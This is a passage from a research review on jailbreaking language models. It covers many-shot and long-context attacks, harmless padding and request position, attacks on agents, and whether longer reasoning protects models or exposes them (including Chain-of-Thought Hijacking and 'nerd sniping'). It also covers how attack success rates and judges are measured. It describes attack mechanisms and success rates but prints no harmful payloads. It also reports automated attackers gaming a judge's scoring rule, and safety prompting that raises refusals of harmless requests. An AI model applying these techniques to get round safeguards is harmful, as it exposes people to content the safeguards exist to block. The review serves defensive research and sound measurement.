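Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, tested whether harmless and harmful examples of compliance have the same effect on a model by varying the two kinds separately. They put up to 128 examples into the earlier turns of a conversation, then asked one of 1,404 harmful questions. When they held the total number of examples constant and raised the harmful share, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3.1 32B and Gemma 4 31B generally complied more often. GPT-OSS-20B rarely complied, whatever the mixture.

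Next, they held the number of harmful examples at 8, 16 or 32 and lengthened the prompt by adding harmless ones. Compliance fell on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B, though it should have risen if length were the cause. On Gemma, each doubling of the harmless examples cut the odds of compliance by about 13%. OLMo showed no clear change, and GPT-OSS-20B showed a tiny increase. Dai and Patel suggest that harmless examples steer some models back toward their usual role as a helpful and harmless assistant.

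In these prompts, the harmless examples came first and the harmful ones last. Dai and Patel also found that later examples have more influence, so the harmless ones lowered compliance even though they came earlier.

This seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, who tested the same Llama 3.1 8B and found that eight harmless examples raised its rate from 2% to 22%. But Kim and colleagues started from a hostile instruction, whereas Dai and Patel started from a set of harmful examples. Harmless exchanges could plausibly help a model start following an instruction it would otherwise reject, but weaken a pattern of harmful answers.

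*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) found a similar dependence on instructions when it tested whether harmful text in a prompt makes a model give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The researchers rewrote the harmless passages to match the harmful ones in length to within two words. When told to continue in the same manner, the model gave misaligned answers 54% of the time after harmful passages and never after harmless ones. Without an instruction to imitate it, harmful text had almost no effect. The study doesn't cover jailbreaks, and its passages were short, but it controls for length, which most long-context experiments don't.

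*Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026), a study of GPT-5.4, reports that frontier models now resist plain harmful examples but remain vulnerable when an attacker restructures the task. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) tested inputs that combine images and text, and found that attacks on GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 still succeeded more often as both the number and the share of harmful examples rose. Harmless examples counteracted this effect, which agrees with Dai and Patel's results on two of their models and is hard to explain by length alone.

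### A request at the front of a long text

The best evidence that harmless text can jailbreak a model without a hostile instruction comes from Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*. They took 80 harmful requests from HarmBench and had a language model write long, harmless, educational passages on related subjects. They then put each request before the related text and asked the target model to respond based on that text.

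The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, for the plain request, the full attack and many-shot jailbreaking, all from the same study.

| Model | Plain request | With harmless text | Many-shot jailbreaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7 | 58.8 | 45.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23.7 | 42.5 | 22.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 58 | 54.5 | 12.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23 | 29 | 50.0 |

The effect was large on Llama and small on Gemini, where a six-percentage-point increase on 80 requests is only about five more successes. Harmful examples worked much better on Gemini, so the content of the text mattered there. On Mistral, many-shot jailbreaking did far worse than making the request directly.

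Mistral's results also show why refusals and successes need separate counts. As the harmless text grew longer, the model refused less often, but its success rate fell slightly because it became worse at carrying out the request. Someone who counted only refusals would have concluded that length made the model more dangerous.

Shah and colleagues compared related text with irrelevant text on Llama 3.1 8B and found that the irrelevant text had much less effect. They suggest that the model attends to related passages, which leaves less attention for the request, and largely ignores irrelevant ones. This fits the attention calculation, in which relevance scores can matter more than the amount of text. But the irrelevant text was HTML, the code behind web pages, and the related text was ordinary prose, so the comparison changed the format as well as the subject. A fair comparison would use ordinary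 prose on an irrelevant subject, such as railways.

They also varied the request's position within 20,000 tokens of text. On Llama, both the success rate and the share of answers that weren't refusals fell steadily as the request moved from the beginning to the end. Qwen2.5 7B refused least when the request was a quarter to halfway through, but it also gave the fewest harmful answers there, apparently because it often overlooked the request. When the request came at the end, Qwen found it and refused more often than when it came first. A browsing agent built on GPT-4o was, like Llama, easier to attack when the harmful goal was at the beginning, across several kinds of attack.

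The reason for the position effect is unclear. Shah and colleagues suggest at one point that a request at the front gets more attention, and at another that models give more weight to nearby text, which would mean that it gets less. More convincingly, they also suggest that because a refusal usually comes straight after the request in safety training, a model may have had little practice at refusing a request it read thousands of words earlier. That would again be mismatched generalisation, though the model's behaviour would look exactly like the result of dilution.

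### What system designers can do

Shah and colleagues advise designers to put the user's question after any long document. This takes no extra work, and the evidence for it is reasonably good on the models they tested, but it won't stop every attack. Kim and colleagues always put the request last, and a hostile instruction near the front still worked on some models. In Fu and colleagues' scattered requests, the harmful content was in the document itself, so a designer couldn't control its position.

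Long text between a system's safety instruction and a jailbreak can also weaken the instruction. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, gave Qwen3.5-4B a safety instruction, followed by text from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, and then a known jailbreak. The instruction gave good protection when there was no text in between. As the text grew longer, the protection weakened, until the model did worse than it did with the same text and no instruction. Lowet and Kurzeja had predicted the weakening, on the theory that the instruction works mainly through attention, but that theory doesn't explain why the instruction eventually made the model less safe. The result comes from one small model and one family of jailbreaks, but many products put their safety instructions at the start of a prompt that grows with the conversation.

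Repeating the instructions near the end may help. Anil and colleagues tested two defences against a many-shot attack with 205 examples on Claude 2.0. Placing sample refusals before the prompt cut the attack's success rate only from 61% to 54%, whereas placing warnings both before and after it cut the rate to 2%. The defences differ in content as well as position, so the comparison doesn't prove that the closing warning made the difference. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) describes a defence that adds one fixed safety example to the end of the prompt and substantially reduces the success of such attacks, which also suggests that the end of the prompt strongly affects the model's response.

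### Agents that have read too much

Agents are the systems most likely to receive very long inputs in normal use, because every web page and tool result stays in their context. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave four models harmful and harmless multi-step tasks with simulated tools, and padded the prompts with up to 200,000 tokens. They used the easiest version of each task, with detailed instructions, so that any failure would be more likely to come from the padding.

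With random tokens placed after the task, refusals of harmful tasks moved in different directions:

- GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of tasks with no padding and about 40% with 200,000 tokens. At 800,000 tokens, it refused less again.
- Grok 4 Fast started at about 80% and refused far less at 200,000 tokens. The abstract puts the final rate at about 10%, while the results section describes it as half the original, so the size of the fall is uncertain.
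- DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less often with up to 50,000 tokens, then more often as it neared its limit of 128,000.
- GPT-5 refused very often throughout.

Grok 4 Fast refused less often in this test but didn't become more dangerous, because it also lost the ability to complete the tasks. Its scores fell sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, even on harmless tasks, and reached zero at 200,000. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the extra refusals, and it is hard to tell whether a model that says it can't help is being cautious or is confused.

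The kind and position of the padding mattered here too. GPT-4.1-nano performed best with coherent prose as padding, less well with random tokens, and worst with a list of other tasks that it had been told to ignore. Both it and Grok 4 Fast performed better when the padding came before the task than when it came after. Shah and colleagues also recommend putting padding first, for safety.

Long contexts also changed when agents refused. Hadeliya and colleagues found that with longer padding, a larger share of refusals came only after the agent had used a tool, especially for Grok 4 Fast. By then, the agent may already have searched for information or contacted an outside service.

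### Why the results conflict

These studies addressed a similar question under very different conditions. Kim and colleagues mostly used a hostile instruction and put the request last. Shah and colleagues used no hostile instruction or harmful examples, and put the request first in text on a related subject. Fu and colleagues placed the request at a random point in unrelated books. Hadeliya and colleagues mostly used random tokens and measured whether agents finished a job. The studies also tested different models. Those whose safeguards failed most easily were mostly open models from 2024, several of them small. Fu and colleagues' models were generally larger and newer, which alone could explain why their safeguards didn't fail as easily.

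No study has varied all of these things together in chat models. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) came closest in *LongGuard*, but they studied filters. They placed harmful passages in harmless Wikipedia text and varied the total length from about 250 to 33,000 words, the passage's position, and whether the surrounding text was related or random. They also made a second set of prompts by repeating the harmful passage until it filled the whole length, so that these prompts were just as long but had no harmless text to dilute the harm.

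On average, the filters' detection of harmful text fell from 76% to 25% in the set with harmless filler, and from 85% to 68% in the set with repeated passages. Most of the loss therefore came from the shrinking share of harmful text, and a smaller part from length itself. Repetition also gave the filters many chances to detect the harm, so this control may understate the effect of length. A filter only has to detect harm, while a chat model also has to respond to it, so the same split may not hold for refusals.

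A factorial experiment, which tests every combination of conditions, could answer this question for chat models. It might use four lengths from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens, five kinds of filler (unrelated prose, related prose, mock Latin, harmless exchanges and harmful exchanges), three positions for the request, and either an ordinary or a hostile instruction. With 120 combinations, 100 harmful requests and 100 similar harmless ones, each model would answer 24,000 prompts totaling about a billion tokens. The harmless requests are essential for checking whether a model can still find and carry out a request under the same conditions.

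If length alone weakens refusal, attack success should rise with length for every filler and position, even under an ordinary instruction. If in-context learning is the cause, success should rise with the number of harmful examples but stay flat as prose filler gets longer. If filler works by diluting attention, related prose should weaken refusal more than mock Latin does, and the effect should shrink when a prompt repeats the request instead of adding filler, as in the *LongGuard* control. If models fail only at judging what they infer, they should refuse these explicit requests in every condition where they can still handle the harmless ones.

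Mismatched generalisation is the hardest to test this way, because its predictions depend on each model's training data. It would help to run the experiment on an open model before and after its developer adds long prompts to its safety training. If training on harmful exchanges protected the model against harmful exchanges but not against harmless ones of the same length, as seems to have happened with Llama 3.1, gaps in training would explain more than length does.

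## Does more reasoning protect a model or expose it?

Many reasoning models have a setting, called reasoning effort, that controls how much they write in their reasoning trace. Researchers disagree about whether a longer trace makes a jailbreak less likely to work. In the detective novel example, a model might use a longer trace to work out that "concealed agency" means the murderer, recall that it must not name the murderer, and refuse. Or it might use the trace to solve the logic puzzle that came with the question, and then give the name as the last line of the solution.

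### OpenAI's test of longer reasoning

The main evidence for protection comes from *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), in which Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI let o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer and measured how often attacks succeeded. They didn't train the models against the attacks.

Most of their tasks were artificial and had a clear right answer. In one, the model had to do a sum while ignoring a marked block of text, which the attacker filled with examples where the answer was always 42. Adding examples made the attack stronger, but with any given number of examples, the attack's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning also mostly defeated instructions planted in web pages. These attacks are closer to prompt injections than to jailbreaks, because the model only has to notice that it shouldn't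 obey part of its input.

Longer reasoning also helped in two tests of real jailbreaks. The first combined 35 known jailbreaks with 60 harmful requests and scored only the worst tenth of the answers to each request. These scores improved almost steadily with more reasoning. In the second, 40 people attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced, until they had 20 working prompts for each level. The researchers then tried each prompt at the other levels.

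| Reasoning level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success rate of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The attackers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest reasoning level as at the lowest, but they still jailbroke the model at every level.

An automated attacker that could rewrite a harmful request up to 25 times usually succeeded within a few tries, however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues blame ambiguity rather than a weakness in the model. The attacker typically began by removing any sign of bad intent, which often left a question that OpenAI's rules allow the model to answer, but the grader compared the answer with the original harmful request. In a related test with requests in the past tense, a general account of how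 people had plagiarised academic work counted as a failure.

The scoring may well have been too strict, but the result still matters for information-overload attacks because InfoFlood also rewrites a request until it works. More reasoning will not make a model refuse a question that its rules permit, and if the answer gives real help with the original aim, the attack has still succeeded.

Zaremba and colleagues also found two ways to turn reasoning against the models. One was a prompt that made o1-mini reason less, which left it more vulnerable. The other, which they called "nerd sniping", drew the model into long, unproductive reasoning. At every reasoning level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of runs with the longest reasoning than in runs of median length. This doesn't prove that longer reasoning caused the failures, because a confusing prompt could cause both.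 But the automated attacker sometimes learned to distract the model with unrelated work, which is the idea behind Chain-of-Thought Hijacking, published nine months later.

### Other models

Open models show a similar split between planted instructions and harmful requests. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models with reasoning budgets of 100 to 16,000 tokens. They cut the reasoning off when it reached the budget and prompted the model to continue if it stopped early. As the budget grew, the share of planted instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to about 75%. Its prompt explicitly told it not to follow them, so it had a clear rule to apply. Longer reasoning made little difference to how models responded to harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of them at every budget.

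Even against planted instructions, more reasoning helped a recent commercial model only slightly. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trained a language model to attack GPT-5.6-Terra and then varied the target's reasoning effort. On one set of agent tasks, a single attempt succeeded 19.4% of the time at low effort, 18.3% at medium and 17.6% at high.

Fu and colleagues found a much larger effect when they scattered pieces of a harmful request through a text. With no surrounding text, GPT-oss-120b's safety ratio rose from 72% at low reasoning effort to 91% at medium and 92% at high. With a context of 64,000 tokens, it rose from 12% to 40% to 63%. Most of the gain took little extra reasoning. Averaged over all lengths, the ratio rose by 38 percentage points from low to medium effort and by another 16 from medium to high, which more than doubled the length of the reasoning.

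They also read GPT-oss-20b's traces at 16,000 tokens to see how it failed. The table gives the share of all answers in each category.

| Effort | Average trace (characters) | Safe | Harm not recognised | Complied with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 311 | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 1,949 | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| High | 3,884 | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

More reasoning mainly helped the model notice the harm. Failures to recognise it fell by more than four fifths, while cases where the model gave a warning but still complied only halved. As a result, the share of harmful answers that came with a warning rose from about 22% at low effort to 43% at high effort. The categories are based on what the model wrote, though, and Fu and colleagues note that better recognition may not be the only reason it became safer.

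Both models in these tests belong to the same family. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-oss-20b to reason about safety rules in its trace. Extra reasoning effort therefore gives it more opportunity to apply that training, and a model without such training may use the extra reasoning differently.

### Evidence that reasoning exposes a model

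Chain-of-Thought Hijacking gives the model a long puzzle before the harmful request. Zhao and colleagues tested the attack on 50 requests while varying GPT-5-mini's reasoning effort setting. It succeeded on 36 requests (72%) at minimal effort, 38 (76%) at low and 34 (68%) at high. Each percentage has a margin of error of about 12 or 13 points, so the differences are well within chance. The test rules out a dramatic benefit from high effort, like the one Fu and colleagues saw, but it can't detect a moderate effect in either direction. Zhao and colleagues also note that the effort setting is not the same as the length of the reasoning trace.

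The better evidence that reasoning exposes a model comes from plain harmful requests. In Zhao and colleagues' own pilot, s1-32B complied more often when it reasoned for longer. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) found the same pattern in three sizes of DeepSeek-R1. Cutting the reasoning limit from 1,024 tokens to a handful steadily lowered the attack success rate on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, and switching reasoning off lowered it further. On WildJailbreak, whose prompts disguise the request, the rate stayed high until the limit dropped below about 32 tokens. Such a low threshold may explain why Wu and colleagues, who never went below 100 tokens, saw so little change, but it doesn't explain the steady fall on StrongREJECT.

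A trace can also be dangerous in itself if the user can read it, as with open models. Suppose each token of reasoning has at least a small chance p of revealing something harmful. Wu and colleagues point out that the chance of at least one such token in a trace of L tokens is then at least

1 − (1 − p)^L

If each token has an independent 0.01% chance of introducing harmful content, the chance that a reasoning trace contains some is about 1% at 100 tokens and 80% at 16,000. In tests on harmful requests, the share of traces free of harmful content fell by 20 to 40 points as the reasoning budget grew. Any longer text has more chances to include something harmful, so this drop doesn't mean that the models' judgement got worse.

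### How a trace carries a decision forward

A reasoning model generates its answer from all the preceding text, including its own reasoning trace. It therefore tends to comply with a request if the trace already contains the start of a plan for helping, and to refuse if the trace mentions a danger.

Yamaguchi and colleagues measured how much a model's reasoning trace determines its answer in four open models. They collected 1,946 harmful or borderline requests, had each model write up to five traces per request, and then generated five answers from each trace. Answers to the same request often differed, but mostly agreed when they came from the same trace. In GPT-oss-20b, the trace almost completely determined whether the model refused.

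To find out where in the trace this happened, they took 32 requests whose outcome depended heavily on the trace, cut the traces after each sentence, and let the model continue from there. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the first sentence often determined whether the model refused. An opening like "someone is asking me how to" led to refusal in all 15 runs, whereas "I'm trying to figure out how someone might" nearly always led to a harmful answer. But another opening that began "I'm trying to figure out" mostly led to refusal, so those words alone didn't determine the outcome. In GPT-oss-20b, the outcome was determined more gradually.

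In a steering experiment on the same DeepSeek model, Yang and colleagues found that a reasoning trace can either protect the model or expose it. The model was harder to steer towards compliance when it had its original trace. But a trace written under steering still led to many harmful answers after the steering had stopped. The original traces that the researchers read gave ethical reasons for refusing, which the steered traces left out, though they didn't test whether those reasons caused the refusals.

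Once a reasoning trace has gone wrong, later reasoning seldom corrects it. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) reports that when a model's reasoning became harmful, its final answer tended to become more harmful too. Ri and colleagues found that the outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the trace. Between 15% and 34% of traces switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and towards compliance, but most switches had no measurable effect on the answer.

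They could even predict the outcome from the model's activations at the first token of the trace, with 76% to 88% accuracy, so the rest of the trace seems to have little effect on the outcome. But Yamaguchi and colleagues cut up only traces for requests that could have either outcome, and such predictions are presumably wrong most often for those requests.

Ri and colleagues also compared each model with reasoning on and off. At least 70% of requests had the same outcome either way. Where the outcome changed, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more with both harmful and harmless requests with reasoning on, while GPT-oss-20b tended to refuse more of both. This makes it less surprising that Fu and colleagues found that reasoning protected GPT-oss, while tests on DeepSeek models found that it made them more vulnerable.

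### What the reasoning is spent on

Both sides could be right if what a model reasons about matters more than how long it reasons. Fu and colleagues' models used their extra reasoning on pieces that led to the harmful request, whereas a hijacked model uses it on a puzzle. Nerd sniping also fits this explanation.

But s1-32B and the DeepSeek models became less safe when they reasoned for longer about plain harmful requests, with no distracting puzzle. A model can spend a long time working out only how to fulfil a request, so reasoning should protect it only when that reasoning is about whether to help.

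*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) offers a rival account, in which extra reasoning mostly helps when the model is already robust or the input resembles its training data. The contrast between GPT-oss and DeepSeek fits this account as well. Fu and colleagues' results fit it on one measure but not on another. A request scattered through 64,000 tokens is presumably less like the training data than the pieces alone, yet raising reasoning effort from low to high increased GPT-oss-120b's safety ratio by 51 points at that length and by only 20 without filler. But the higher effort removed 58% of the low-effort failures at 64,000 tokens and 71% without filler, as the rival account would predict.

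An experiment could separate length from content by giving a model ready-made reasoning traces of, say, 500, 4,000 and 32,000 tokens. At each length, one version would work on a puzzle, another would plan how to carry out the request, and a third would weigh whether to help without reaching a verdict. Every trace would end with the same sentence, and the researchers would count refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. If length weakens refusal, compliance with harmful requests should rise with length in all three versions. If content matters more, compliance should fall or stay flat as the third version gets longer, and should be higher in the other two at every length.

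No study from 2026 has varied length and content independently in this way, but two come close. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) forced two small DeepSeek models to begin their reasoning with text about safety. Forcing just the first token cut the attack success rate on StrongREJECT from 49% to 20% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 37% to 4% in the 8-billion one. An eight-token opening was slightly less effective, with rates of 25% and 11%. A small change in content had a large effect, although the study did not test the effect of thousands of tokens. Openings like this can also make a model refuse more harmless requests. When Ri and colleagues added a short safety reminder to Olmo-3-7B-Think's reasoning, compliance with harmful requests fell from 71% to 31%, but refusals of harmless ones rose from 21% to 49%.

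The other study, *RAPO* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), measured how much of Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning concerned safety when it was given jailbreak prompts at three levels of complexity.

| Complexity | Average reasoning (tokens) | Safety share when jailbroken | Safety share when refusing | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 371 | 27.2% | 55.1% | 9% |
| Medium | 712 | 18.7% | 41.9% | 36% |
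| High | 1,096 | 6.4% | 24.8% | 58% |

More complex prompts led to more reasoning, a smaller share of it about safety, and more successful attacks. Wei, Zhang and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which a prompt is an equal mixture of one harmful concept, c₀, and k harmless ones:

x₀ = (c₀ + c₁ + … + cₖ) / (k + 1)

Under their assumptions, the number of safety judgements needed for a refusal grows at least in proportion to k. Roughly, the harmful concept makes up a smaller part of a more complex prompt, so each judgement about it counts for less.

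The figures fit the narrower reconciliation, but they are only correlations. If a model is already going to refuse, its trace will naturally contain sentences explaining why, so the safety reasoning may be a result of the refusal rather than its cause.

Their training experiment gives stronger evidence of cause and effect. They first taught the model to open its reasoning with a safety analysis, which cut the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 71% to 36%. Further training lowered the rate to 34% when it rewarded only suitable safety reasoning, to 22% when it rewarded only the right final response (a refusal or an answer, as appropriate), and to 16% when it rewarded both. Better safety reasoning therefore seems to help mainly when training also rewards the model for acting on it.

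## How attacks and defences are measured

InfoFlood reached an attack success rate of 96% on GPT-4o, and Chain-of-Thought Hijacking reached 94% on Claude 4 Sonnet. How far to trust such figures depends on which requests the researchers used, how they judged the answers, how many attempts the attacker had and whether the answers were useful.

The usual definition comes from Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*:

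ASR = [c(f(x₁), y) + c(f(x₂), y) + … + c(f(x_N), y)] / N

Here y is the harmful behaviour the attacker wants, x₁ to x_N are the prompts the attack produces, and f(x) is the model's answer to prompt x. The judge, c, gives 1 if the answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The formula only averages the judge's scores, and researchers choose everything that goes into it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many claims about which attack is stronger or which system is safer are based on comparing rates that were obtained under different conditions or that don't measure what they are supposed to.

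### The requests

InfoFlood's success rate on GPT-4o was about a third lower on JailbreakHub than on AdvBench, though only the requests had changed.

AdvBench, the source of the requests behind the 96% figure, has well-known faults. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports that a language model wrote the 520 requests and that 24 of them ask for bomb-making instructions. One weakness in a model can therefore count as many successes. Many of the answers are also easy to find online. One of the HarmBench researchers could satisfy half of a random sample of 20 AdvBench requests with a short Google search.

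HarmBench has 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 involving images. A hundred of the text behaviours are "contextual", meaning that the request refers to a passage supplied with it. A researcher who tried a sample of these requests could not fulfil any of them by searching, so a model that answers them gives an attacker more real help. Attacks also succeeded considerably more often on contextual behaviours.

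*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) pairs each of 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic. In the detective novel example, the harmful request would ask for the murderer's name and the harmless one might ask how critics received the ending. A model that refuses both is probably reacting to the topic.

Some test sets include requests that models will answer without any jailbreak, and these raise the success rate of every attack. Souly and colleagues therefore kept only requests that the major developers' models refused. Their 313 requests also have answers that a person with internet access could write and check within an hour. Researchers who use other sets can partly account for the inflated success rates by reporting how often models answer the same requests without a jailbreak.

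### The judge

Researchers judge answers in three main ways. The simplest is to search for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and count every answer without one as a success. Another is to train a classifier on answers that people have labelled. The third is to instruct a general-purpose language model to give a verdict or a score.

Suppose the model in the novel example replies, "What a delicious question! The culprit was someone the victim trusted." The model hasn't refused, so a search for refusal phrases counts the attack as a success, even though the reply doesn't name the culprit. A good classifier should count it as a failure, and a scoring model might give the answer 2 out of 5.

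Chao and colleagues tested six judges on 300 prompts and answers, using the majority vote of three experts as the correct label. The first three columns of figures in the table show their results, in per cent. The last column applies each judge's error rates to a hypothetical attack with a true success rate of 50%.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Harmless answers marked harmful | Harmful answers missed | Rate reported when the true rate is 50% |
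|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 56.0 | 64.2 | 9.1 | 78 |
| HarmBench classifier | 78.3 | 26.8 | 12.7 | 57 |
| Llama Guard | 72.0 | 9.0 | 60.9 | 24 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7 | 13.2 | 10.9 | 51 |
| GPT-4 with instructions | 90.3 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 50 |
| Llama 3 70B with instructions | 90.7 | 11.6 | 5.5 | 53 |

If p is the true success rate, m the share of harmful answers that the judge misses and w the share of harmless answers that it wrongly marks as harmful, then

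reported rate = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)w

From the same answers, one research team could report 24% and another 78%. The errors also distort the reported rate most when an attack is weak. If an attack never works, p is zero and the reported rate equals w, so a team that searches for refusal phrases could report a success rate of 64%.

Souly and colleagues found a similar bias in a larger set of 1,361 answers, which five people had rated for harm, with the ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Searching for refusal phrases overstated the average harm by 0.48. It also tended to rank the attacks in the wrong order, with a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking. Xu and colleagues used this kind of search to get their figure of 88.3% for the fictional court case.

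The two comparisons gave different results for the HarmBench classifier. It wrongly marked more than a quarter of harmless answers as harmful in Chao and colleagues' test, but showed almost no average bias in Souly and colleagues' test. The tests used different answers and asked the human raters different questions. A judge that works well on one kind of attack may fail on another, so researchers who study dense or scattered requests should compare their judge's ratings with human ratings of answers to those requests.

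Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the maximum length of the model's answers, in tokens, shifted attack success rates by up to 30% when the judge searched for set phrases. A refusal phrase has more chances to appear in a longer answer. They fixed the length at 512 tokens, but earlier papers had used various lengths or did not report them.

### When the attack can see the judge

In InfoFlood, the same judge guides the attack and grades it. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 10% of failed answers. If an attack fails ten times and the judge's mistakes are independent, the judge has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, chance of passing at least one of those failures. Requiring a top score, as Yadav and colleagues did, should make false passes rarer, but each retry still adds another chance of one.

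Automated attackers also learn to exploit a judge's quirks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) trained one to make a model print a chosen phrase. Their scoring rule rewarded it for making that phrase more probable, and it learned to earn a high score by repeating a string many times. This exploits a known tendency of language models and is little evidence about the defence under test, so they checked every successful attack by hand. Mazeika and colleagues recommend another safeguard, a second judge that the attacker cannot access. They also test judges on unusual cases, such as an answer that opens with a refusal and then complies, or a harmless paragraph unrelated to the request.

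### The threshold

A judge that scores responses needs a threshold for what counts as a successful attack. Yadav et al. and Fu et al. counted only top scores. This guards against overstating how well an attack works, but it can make a model look safer than it is.

Souly and colleagues avoid a cut-off by grading the help that an answer gives:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A language model rates how specific and how convincing the answer is from 1 to 5, and the ratings are rescaled from 0 to 1. An answer rated 2 for specificity and 4 for convincingness gets 0.25 and 0.75, which average to a score of 0.5. A refusal gets 0, and so does a rambling answer with no usable content. An average score of 0.5 across answers could mean that every answer was mediocre or that half were excellent. The second case is more dangerous, so researchers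 should also publish the spread of scores.

### How much chance could explain

The 96% for InfoFlood on GPT-4o is 48 successes out of 50 requests. If another 50 requests of the same kind had happened to be in the test, the result would probably have been slightly different. The Wilson interval estimates how much a proportion could vary in this way:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

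Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of requests, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.96 and n = 50, the interval runs from about 87% to 99%. (The simpler textbook formula gives an upper limit above 100%.)

Testing 50 requests is enough to distinguish some attacks but not others. On GPT-4o, the best rival attack succeeded on 28 of 50 requests, which gives a confidence interval of roughly 42% to 69%, so InfoFlood's lead was almost certainly not due to chance. On Llama 3.1 8B, InfoFlood scored 100% and the same rival 94%, a gap of three requests that chance could easily explain.

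The confidence interval accounts only for chance in which requests were sampled for the test. It doesn't account for a biased judge or for test requests that are easier than those a real attacker would make, so a rate of 96% with a narrow interval can still be wrong.

### How many tries

An attack that works 20% of the time on each try will work at least once in ten independent tries with probability

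1 − (1 − 0.2)¹⁰ = 0.89

So the same attack could honestly appear as 20% in one paper and 89% in another.

However, the tries have to be independent, and often they aren't. If an attack always works on one fifth of the requests and never on the rest, its average is also 20% per try, but it still succeeds on only 20% of the requests after ten tries. Telling these cases apart requires repeated tries on each request. Repeating tries doesn't help under HarmBench's standard procedure, because the model always picks its most probable next token and so gives the same answer to the same prompt every time.

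An attacker can also switch methods. Souly and colleagues ran 37 jailbreaks on their full set of requests. Against GPT-4o, the strongest single jailbreak averaged 0.74. Taking the best of the 37 answers to each request raised the average score to 0.95. A patient attacker who can recognise the best answer may get results closer to the second figure.

Researchers must also choose which version of an attack to report. InfoFlood, for example, depends on a rewriting prompt that the researchers refined through many experiments, and a different wording might do much better or worse. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that researchers should report how success varies across versions of the same attack, because a single rate does not show this variation.

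The behaviour of a commercial target model can also change with its system prompt, its reasoning setting or an unannounced update, while its name stays the same. Language models used as judges have the same problem, which is partly why Mazeika and colleagues trained an open classifier that later researchers could still run.

### Answers that are no use to the attacker

Shah and colleagues reported two measures for their long-text attack. The non-refusal rate was the share of answers that didn't begin with a standard refusal phrase, and the attack success rate was the share that HarmBench's classifier judged to have carried out the request. On Mistral 7B, longer text raised the non-refusal rate but slightly lowered the attack success rate, so most of the additional non-refusals didn't help the attacker.

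The attack success rate is the better measure of the two, but it doesn't show that an answer is correct. HarmBench counts a clear attempt at the harmful task as a success even if, for instance, the code doesn't work. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule to separate a model's safeguards from its skill. The rule suits a developer who wants to know whether the model refused, but someone estimating the danger also needs to know whether the code would run.

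When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce a published 43% success rate for translating requests into Scots Gaelic, GPT-4's answers were mostly vague or incoherent. They suspected that jailbreaks make models less capable, and tested this in two ways. They applied 37 jailbreaks to harmful requests and sent them to Dolphin, a model trained to drop its safeguards, so that refusals wouldn't affect the results. They also applied the jailbreaks to 171 harmless multiple-choice questions and gave those to GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals tended to produce worse answers.

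Part of that pattern may come from how non-refusals were counted. Any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a non-refusal, so an encoding that made a model produce nonsense would appear very good at preventing refusals. The low scores for answer quality don't depend on this count, though, and they show that many jailbreaks do damage the answers.

### The jailbreak tax

Few researchers can judge whether a set of weapons instructions would work, and nobody should test them. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers, so that the answers they gave once jailbroken could be checked. The detective novel has the same advantage, since anyone who has finished it can check the culprit's name.

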